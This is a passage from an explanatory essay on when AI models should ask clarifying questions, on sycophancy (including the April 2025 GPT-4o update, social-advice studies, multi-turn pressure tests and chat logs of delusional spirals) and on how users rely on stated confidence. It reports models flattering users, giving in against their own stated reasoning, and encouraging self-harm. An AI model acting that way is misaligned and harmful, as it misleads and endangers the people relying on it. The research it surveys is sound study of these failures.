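| Maths: share of correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% | 32% |

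These are absolute gains of two to four points from a low starting level, and the trained model still failed more than four-fifths of the programming and maths problems. Interactivity rose by 46.3 per cent, but the training rewarded it directly. On a separate test, the model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90 to 72 per cent.

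In a user study, 201 online workers wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the untrained model, the prompted one or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time than with the untrained model and 15.6 per cent less than with the prompted one. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". Telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough, since what it asks and when also matter.

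However, the design of this study favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants first wrote notes answering at least six planning questions. They were then told not to paste all their notes into the chat at once, and to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so nobody could stop after a good first draft. The results are encouraging for people with a rough plan and half an hour, but they are weak evidence about someone who wants an email written in two minutes.

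A model trained on simulated users may also learn to ask questions that suit them better than real users. The simulated user in CollabLLM could see the finished document and was told to supply details when the assistant asked for them. For realism, Wu and colleagues also told it to start vaguely, save effort and make occasional mistakes, but it always had an answer and never got bored or left the conversation. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients were a poor guide to how well real people would do. The study with 201 people partly checks whether the model's questions suit real users, though its participants had much the same instructions as the simulated user: know roughly what you want, reveal it gradually, and answer questions.

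### Questions in creative work

The employee knows when the tank will arrive, so the assistant only has to ask her. Someone looking for an idea may not have one until a question prompts it. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested how much it matters who leads in such work. They randomly assigned 486 people in the UK to five groups and asked them for new uses for car parts such as cameras or speakers.

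One group worked alone and another had an ordinary chat with GPT-4.1. In the rewriting group, participants entered an idea of up to ten words and the model developed it. In the suggestion group, the model offered alternatives and improvements, and participants revised their own idea. In the question group, the model supplied facts and analogies from other fields to help participants think of alternatives, then asked targeted questions about the one they chose. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the results.

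| | Idea quality | Diversity of ideas | Sense of ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas, but they resembled each other more, and people felt less ownership of them. Questions also raised quality significantly, while keeping the ideas diverse and preserving most of that ownership. Suggestions took almost as much effort as questions but didn't significantly improve quality. Diversity was measured by how much each idea differed, on average, from the others in its group in wording and meaning.

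When the researchers read 20 conversations from each of the four groups with AI, they found that 90 per cent of participants in the rewriting group had accepted the model's version without developing it further. In the question group, someone who had proposed using car cameras for video calls learned from the model that the cameras also work in the dark, and turned the idea into a system for detecting threats. The model supplied that fact, so the benefit can't be due to questions alone. The procedure for the question group also included information and analogies.

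A second study, in which 640 people invented products for students, again found that questions and rewriting led to better ideas, but found no such gain from suggestions. This time, suggestions kept ideas more diverse than rewriting did. In an added group, the model developed the idea over several steps and participants chose between versions. This group's ideas were about as diverse as those of the question group, so the loss of diversity seems to come from rewriting in one go. Questions still left people with a much stronger sense of ownership than either form of rewriting.

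Horvitz's rule can fit these results if a question's value includes how it helps the user think. But that value differs between people and tasks. An employee answering her fortieth complaint of the week probably doesn't want to think harder about it, and might prefer the option that takes 41 points of effort to the one that takes 60.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little or no input from the user, so it can do hours of work on a wrong assumption. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents ask questions when they should. For the test, GPT-4o shortened 500 real reports of software problems, removing details such as error messages. A simulated user with the full report answered the agent's questions.

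When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, every agent solved more of the shortened problems, up to 74 per cent more than when it didn't ask. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the performance it had with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54 per cent. But the agents almost never asked unless explicitly prompted to.

The models also had trouble telling when a question was necessary. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 per cent of the incomplete reports and asked needlessly about 8 per cent of the complete ones. Strongly encouraging it to ask reduced these figures to 18 and 3 per cent. The same encouragement led Llama 3.1 to ask questions about 93 per cent of the complete reports, while Qwen 3 Coder asked none under any of the prompts that made asking optional.

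Newer agents can do better when developers train them to decide when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in 83.95 per cent of all cases, vague and clear. Some tests make the decision easier by telling the agent when to ask. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the agent a standing instruction to ask whenever a task is ambiguous, so a good score doesn't show that it would ask without being told to.

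The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* read the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, averaged six questions compared with Sonnet 4's four, but got hardly any more information. Searching first spares the user unnecessary questions, but the agent needs to know when to stop. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the shop's records contain the delivery date, and that each search has a 60 per cent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the date is less likely to be in the records at all, so the second has a 17 per cent chance and the third 8 per cent. At some point it is better to ask the user than to search again.

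This calculation comes from a model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), which also gives a reason for asking early. If an agent has other parts of the task to do, it can work on them while it waits, and the answer may arrive before the agent needs it. This benefit disappears when the agent has nothing else to do.

The best time to ask also depends on what information is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), researchers gave agents the missing information at set points during long tasks. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10 per cent of the work, while information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. An agent can therefore search for a missing file before it asks, but it should clarify what the user wants at the start.

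### Speaking up unprompted

An assistant that speaks without being asked has to justify interrupting the user as well as the question it asks. LookOut offered help to people who were reading their email and had not requested it. Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that this time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut waited accordingly before offering help. If the user ignored the offer, its animated character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The wait was longer when the user was more likely to want help.

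Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents Horvitz's rule as the foundation for proactive systems. Chat makes proactive help less disruptive. An assistant that is already replying to the shop employee can add that the customer has complained twice before, and she only has to read one more sentence. A notification with the same words disrupts her much more if it arrives while she is serving someone.

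Asking questions causes more delay when several agents share one person. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that stop at the same moment, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each question may be worth asking, but answering one delays the other. Wang and colleagues proved that no method is always best if it ranks each question by looking only at that question's own task.

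The proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for when to ask. It also lets an agent withdraw a question if the agent finds the answer first. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the agent knows its chances of finding the information, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

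### A draft or a question

The best argument for guessing is that a user's corrections to a draft also reveal what they want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a modern version of Horvitz's calculation. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and estimate how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, judges how much better the next reply would be, and subtracts the effort of reading and answering. It does the same for a draft that the user can correct, and asks the question only if its estimated net benefit is higher.

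When simulated users could correct an answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods didn't adapt like this. In a test with simulated household tasks, where the user couldn't correct the result, its questions were more valuable. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, generally asked less when they had more time to think. The researchers have yet to test REVOIR with real people, who may correct less reliably than simulated ones.

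Reading a draft can also help people notice what they forgot to say. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which researchers revised a question after reading the answer from a deep research agent, a system that searches many sources and writes a long report. In 176 of them, the researchers added information missing from the first question, most often limits on scope, such as the period or place, and precise technical terms. The conversations came from only three people.

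However, these people had to read a whole report to find out, and many readers wouldn't notice that anything was wrong. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from questions in existing tests, the agents' reports answered the original questions less well, but their citations were as accurate as before, so checking the sources wouldn't have revealed the problem. The agents usually didn't detect that something was missing, and when they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on.

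Reports that stated their assumptions still lost quality, and in three of the four conditions they lost more than reports from agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. This is probably because agents noticed the worst gaps, where any guess was risky. Nobody had a chance to reject the assumptions, so the result is evidence against completing a long report on a guess, but much weaker evidence against showing a short draft and waiting for a correction.

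A short draft therefore suits the shop employee, who can spot a wrong date before the letter goes out. Asking first is safer when a patient can't judge the advice, or when later work in a long task builds on the first guess.

An assistant can also do part of the work and leave the uncertain part open. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. For the shop, an assistant could write the letter with a blank for the delivery date and ask beneath it when the tank will arrive.

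## Agreement that misleads

When the shop employee corrects a delivery date, the assistant should normally accept the correction, because she has information about the stock that it lacks. But an assistant that accepts every correction will also accept the wrong ones. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

Much agreeable behaviour falls outside this definition. An assistant can criticise politely, since politeness concerns how it says something. On matters of taste, such as whether a letter should be short, the user's preference settles the question, so going along with it misleads nobody. An assistant may also change its answer because the user gave it a good reason.

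### Three conversations

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The employee asks whether a customer who wrote 34 days after ordering is too late, and the assistant says yes. She then pastes in a clause that counts the 30 days from delivery, and adds that the parcel took two weeks to arrive. The customer therefore wrote only 20 days after delivery, so the assistant should change its answer.

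Now suppose that the policy really does count from the order date. The employee says she is sure the customer is in time, and when the assistant explains why not, she repeats it more firmly. Her first objection deserves some weight, since she works there. If the assistant's answer had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and she would object to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones (the numbers are made up), the chance that it is right falls to

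0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69 per cent.

When a user objects, the assistant should be less certain and might ask her to check the policy. Repeating the objection adds almost no evidence, because she would probably repeat it whether she is right or wrong, so an assistant that gives in on the third repetition is being sycophantic.

In the last conversation, the employee shows the assistant a letter she has spent all morning on and asks how good it is. The letter has three paragraphs blaming the courier and never mentions the refund. The assistant can praise the opening if it is friendly. But it should tell her that the refund offer is missing, because calling the letter excellent would please her only until the customer wrote back.

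Tests of sycophancy don't always distinguish such cases. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark that scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy, criticises an earlier test, SycEval, for counting every changed answer as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, contested or refuted, and counts agreement as a failure only when the claim called for a challenge.

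Sycophancy is also a failure of teamwork, because a partner is supposed to catch errors. Suppose the employee makes mistakes in 10 letters out of 100 and the assistant notices the mistakes in 8 of them. If she disputes every objection and the assistant withdraws half of them, 6 faulty letters go out instead of 2. She will probably trust those letters more than if nobody had checked them.

A concession also stays in the context. Once the assistant has written that the customer is in time, later drafts may treat the point as settled. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites a finding from SycEval that a model that has given in often keeps agreeing in later turns. It is unclear how much the concession itself contributes to this, since a model that gives in once may already be inclined to give in.

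### How training rewards agreement

In preference training, raters may favour replies that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. Assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a famous poem, although they could name the poet when asked.

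To see whether human judgements encourage such agreement, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each reply was. They used a statistical model to predict from these features which reply the rater had preferred. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

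Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose agreeing replies win 56 per cent of comparisons with otherwise equal ones. By the formula for reward models given earlier, they score higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the model that best satisfies the training objective multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(0.24/β), which is about 11 when β is 0.1. A model that used to agree with mistaken users 10 per cent of the time would do so about 55 per cent of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and rewards for accuracy counteract the shift towards agreement.

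Sharma and colleagues' results on training were mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of several replies, two forms of sycophancy fell, but a reward model prompted to favor truthful replies chose less sycophantic ones than Claude 2's did.

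"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared replies to 266 common misconceptions. A reward model preferred a persuasive reply that confirmed the misconception to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the reply that confirmed the misconception 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and had little reason to feel flattered, so they probably couldn't tell which reply was true.

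Newer evidence suggests that human preferences favour agreement less strongly and less uniformly than earlier work indicated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies from three collections of preference data. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries. It was often largest when the user was right, but for mistaken claims about moral and personal matters it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. How far preference data favour agreement therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

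Developers also use language models as raters, and these can accidentally reward agreement. The same researchers had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with 20 such sets of criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The difference was modest, even though the researchers had selected the values most likely to produce one.

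### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

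OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and launched the update. Measuring whether users liked the replies was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because users tend to like sycophantic replies.

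OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system message to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the user data looked good. Neither account gives figures for how much each change in the update contributed to the sycophancy, so the explanation remains the company's judgement.

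### Advice about personal conflicts

A model can tell users what they want to hear even when they make no factual claim it could check, such as when someone asks whether they treated a friend badly. *ELEPHANT* (2025) calls this social sycophancy and defines it as excessively protecting the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models did so on average 48 per cent more often than human advisers, which appears to mean 48 percentage points above a human rate of 39 per cent. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the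 community had agreed that the writer had. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. In one case that The Decoder quotes, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect readers. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a conflict whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight turns. The last two columns of the table show how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

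| Experiment | People | Also varied | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | Warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict | 801 | Reply attributed to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed author significantly affected these two outcomes. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

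However, the experiments compared agreement only with disapproval, so they can't show how far either one moved people from what they would have thought on their own. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval. The live conflicts also had no verdict from Reddit. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. The live study does show that a model which takes the user's side, whether or not the user is right, can change what people intend to do about their own relationships.

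Another test presents a model with each side of the same moral conflict in turn, which avoids having to decide who is right or rely on Reddit's moral standards. According to *When the market asks no price*, *ELEPHANT* found that models affirmed both sides in 48 per cent of cases. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong isn't giving either of them useful advice.

### Pressure and memory

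Models that resist one objection may still give in to the tenth. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who held a mistaken belief and argued for it for up to 25 turns, responding each time to the assistant's latest reply. They used 100 questions based on a false assumption and 100 based on a stereotype. They counted a model as having collapsed if it asserted the falsehood, or asserted the stereotype as a general truth.

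| Share that had collapsed | False assumption, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include some questions (2 to 8 per cent) where the model didn't state the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

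In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained correctly that the sensors detect metal, held that position for eleven turns and gave in on the twelfth. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply contained no such note. Tang and colleagues analysed cases in which a model gave in and its reasoning was readable. In 50 to 89 per cent of them, the reasoning still contained the correct position. They conclude that the model chooses to please the user. The evidence does not establish this, since written reasoning need not reveal what determined the answer, but it does rule out simple ignorance in the cases where the correct position was present.

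Few real users argue for 25 turns, and *FIGS* describes these conversations as near-continuous cross-examination. The simulated user also had to bring a new argument every time, which is harder to resist than the employee who repeats herself. But most of the arguments were fallacies. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often, in 44.3 per cent of the turns that used them.

Stored information about a user can have a similar effect without any argument. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw undue agreement, each written for a particular fictional person, and sent them to 14 models. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o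 Mini. It was smaller when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message.

Models also agreed most with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Without any profile, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2 per cent for these users and 14.0 per cent for those who seemed open to disagreement. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chats. But they suggest that an assistant with memory should use its notes more freely to set the tone of a letter than to decide whether a customer has met a deadline.

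### Conversations that reinforced delusions

The most serious reports concern people who came to hold outlandish beliefs over long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

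For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o, from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

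The paper puts the share of sycophantic messages at over 70 per cent in one place and over 80 in another. Both figures are hard to interpret because the paper counted even summarising what the user had said as sycophancy. *Characterizing the spiral* points out that people writing about these cases use "sycophancy" for several things, including endorsing a belief, elaborating on it and mirroring the user's emotions. Because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed, their logs can't show how common such conversations are or whether the chatbot's agreement caused the delusions.

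Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a chatbot's agreement could lead a user to a false belief. The user starts out thinking a true view and a false one equally likely. In each round she states one of them, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth, and reports one. She assumes that it chose at random and updates her belief rationally. Each report multiplies the odds she gives the view it favours by 1.5, so she becomes over 99 per cent sure of a view once it has twelve more reports in its favour than the other.

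A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the view the user has just expressed, and invents it if necessary. When a chatbot did this in every round, half of the users ended up 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. Users of an impartial chatbot very rarely became that sure of it. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the risk significantly.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Only 40 per cent of the facts support the false view, but the chance that at least one of two true facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. A user who voices that view therefore usually hears something in its favour. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. Real people can ask a friend or look things up, so the simulation can't predict how often anyone will be misled, but it shows that selective agreement can mislead a careful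 reasoner using only true statements.

### Needless contradiction

Developers have written rules against sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it when the GPT-4o update went out. Under the 2025 version, the assistant should keep the facts the same however a question is phrased, and should be a firm sounding board for people's work rather than a source of automatic praise. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also rules out flattery, and allows Claude to be tactful as long as it doesn't mislead people. These documents describe what companies are aiming for, and models still differ greatly. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test without profiles, inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across models.

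A developer could reach a rate of zero by training a model to dispute everything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a strong challenge to a valid claim inappropriate pushback, but their main measure doesn't count it, so a low score alone doesn't prove good judgement. Suppose the employee is right about 95 points out of 100, and the assistant objects to 80 per cent of her wrong points and 20 per cent of her right ones. It will raise 4 justified objections and 19 mistaken ones. She will soon stop reading them and miss the 4 useful ones. A good test therefore needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

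### Whether users are entitled to agreement

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to return to the model that gave them. If adults prefer an assistant that takes their side, it can seem paternalistic for a company to choose a more critical one for them. OpenAI partly accepted this in its first account of the GPT-4o update, where it argued that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

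The argument is convincing for tone, and for encouragement that someone has knowingly asked for. A person who wants cheering on before a job interview isn't deceived by it. But participants in the experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They liked what they took to be an independent opinion, and their ratings don't show that they would have wanted the same response if they had known the model would take anyone's side.

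The employee who asked for praise may similarly want to feel better about her morning's work, or to know whether the letter is ready to send. She can't learn whether it is ready from praise she would have received for any letter. If it is unclear which she wants, the assistant could say what works in the letter and then mention that the refund is missing, a comment she is free to ignore. The answer also matters to the customer, who has no say in how agreeable the shop's assistant is.

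## Fluency, human likeness and how far users rely on the answer

Assistants make mistakes, so users have to decide which answers to accept. Their reliance is appropriate when they accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. Unlike trust, which is an attitude, reliance is a behavior, so researchers can count how often it happens.

### Equal acceptance, unequal accuracy

Suppose Ana and Ben at the shop each ask an assistant 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a customer qualifies for a refund. For each of them, the assistant is right 80 times, and each accepts 80 of its answers (the numbers are made up).

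| | Assistant right (80 answers) | Assistant wrong (20 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | Appropriate reliance: Ana 76, Ben 64 | Overreliance: Ana 4, Ben 16 |
| User rejects | Underreliance: Ana 4, Ben 16 | Appropriate rejection: Ana 16, Ben 4 |

Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so Ana makes 92 correct decisions and Ben makes only 68. Ben accepts four in five of the assistant's answers, whether they are right or wrong. Trusting the assistant more could raise his total to at most 80, which he would reach by accepting every answer. To do better, he needs some sign of which answers are wrong.

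### What people hear in an answer

In conversation, people judge how sure a speaker is partly from the way an answer sounds. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, had listeners judge recorded answers to general-knowledge questions. Listeners thought a speaker was less likely to know the answer when it came after a long pause or with a rising tone. These cues were useful because speakers did hesitate more over answers they were less sure of.

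Writing hides the pauses heard in speech, but readers look for other signs of knowledge, such as detail, correct terms and a clear structure. Someone who knows nothing about refund law would struggle to write three orderly paragraphs on it, so such paragraphs are some evidence that a person knows the subject, but an assistant can write them just as easily when it is wrong. The probabilities the model computes for its possible answers help indicate how likely it is to be right, but the user sees only the words.

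*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them, to measure how much information about the answers' reliability readers miss. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and their confidence was the probability they gave to the letter they chose. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions and was then asked whether each of its answers was true. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true". The 301 participants saw only the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

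One way to score such estimates is to sort them into bands by confidence and compare each band with the results:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − share of right answers in band b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the band and N is the total. If readers are 90 per cent confident about the answers in a band and 60 per cent are right, that band adds 30 points to the error, weighted by its size. The readers' error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because the readers were too confident.

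A second score measures how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, regardless of the general level of confidence. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models' own probabilities scored between 75 and 78 per cent, and the readers' confidence scored 59 or 60 per cent.

A further experiment varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent on this task with long explanations and 57 per cent when shown only the model's answer and stated confidence.

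Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both scores improved, but participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. A participant who knows that an answer is doubtful still may not know which of the other three is right. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

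The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. With a newer model and easier questions, high confidence would be misplaced less often, but readers would still have little to help them find the remaining errors.

### "I'm not sure, but"

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to say when it is unsure. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Copilot replies from July 2023. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…").

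| | Plain AI answers | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Final answer same as the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |

Personal hedges significantly improved accuracy over plain answers, but the gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People with no AI were the most accurate, partly because 93 per cent of them said they had searched the web, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw plain AI answers.

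The harm came from the questions the AI got wrong. People shown plain answers got 33.0 per cent of these questions right, so they accepted about two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers. People without AI got 64.7 per cent of the same questions right. When the AI was right, people shown plain answers were correct 88.5 per cent of the time.

In the group with personal hedges, a hedge lowered accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 per cent when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 per cent when it was wrong. The hedges were random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong and could only make people more careful in general. That pays when half the answers are wrong. If the same effects held for an assistant that is right with probability a, random hedging would change accuracy by

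8.4 × (1 − a) − 3.0 × a = 8.4 − 11.4a points,

which is a gain only when a is below about 74 per cent. For an assistant that is right nine times out of ten, random hedges would lower accuracy by almost two points. Hedges on such an assistant's answers have to fall mostly on the wrong ones to be useful. This is a rough calculation, since Kim and colleagues treat the split as exploratory, and people may stop noticing a phrase they see every day.

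How far people rely on an answer also depends heavily on the exact phrase used to express confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84 per cent with "I'm pretty confident it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But a model that used "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" interchangeably could change how often people rely on its answers, even if the choice of phrase reflected no difference in certainty.

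Current models are not much more careful than that. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" consistently but differently from people. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They took the average confidence across all sentences containing "perhaps" as the word's meaning for that model.

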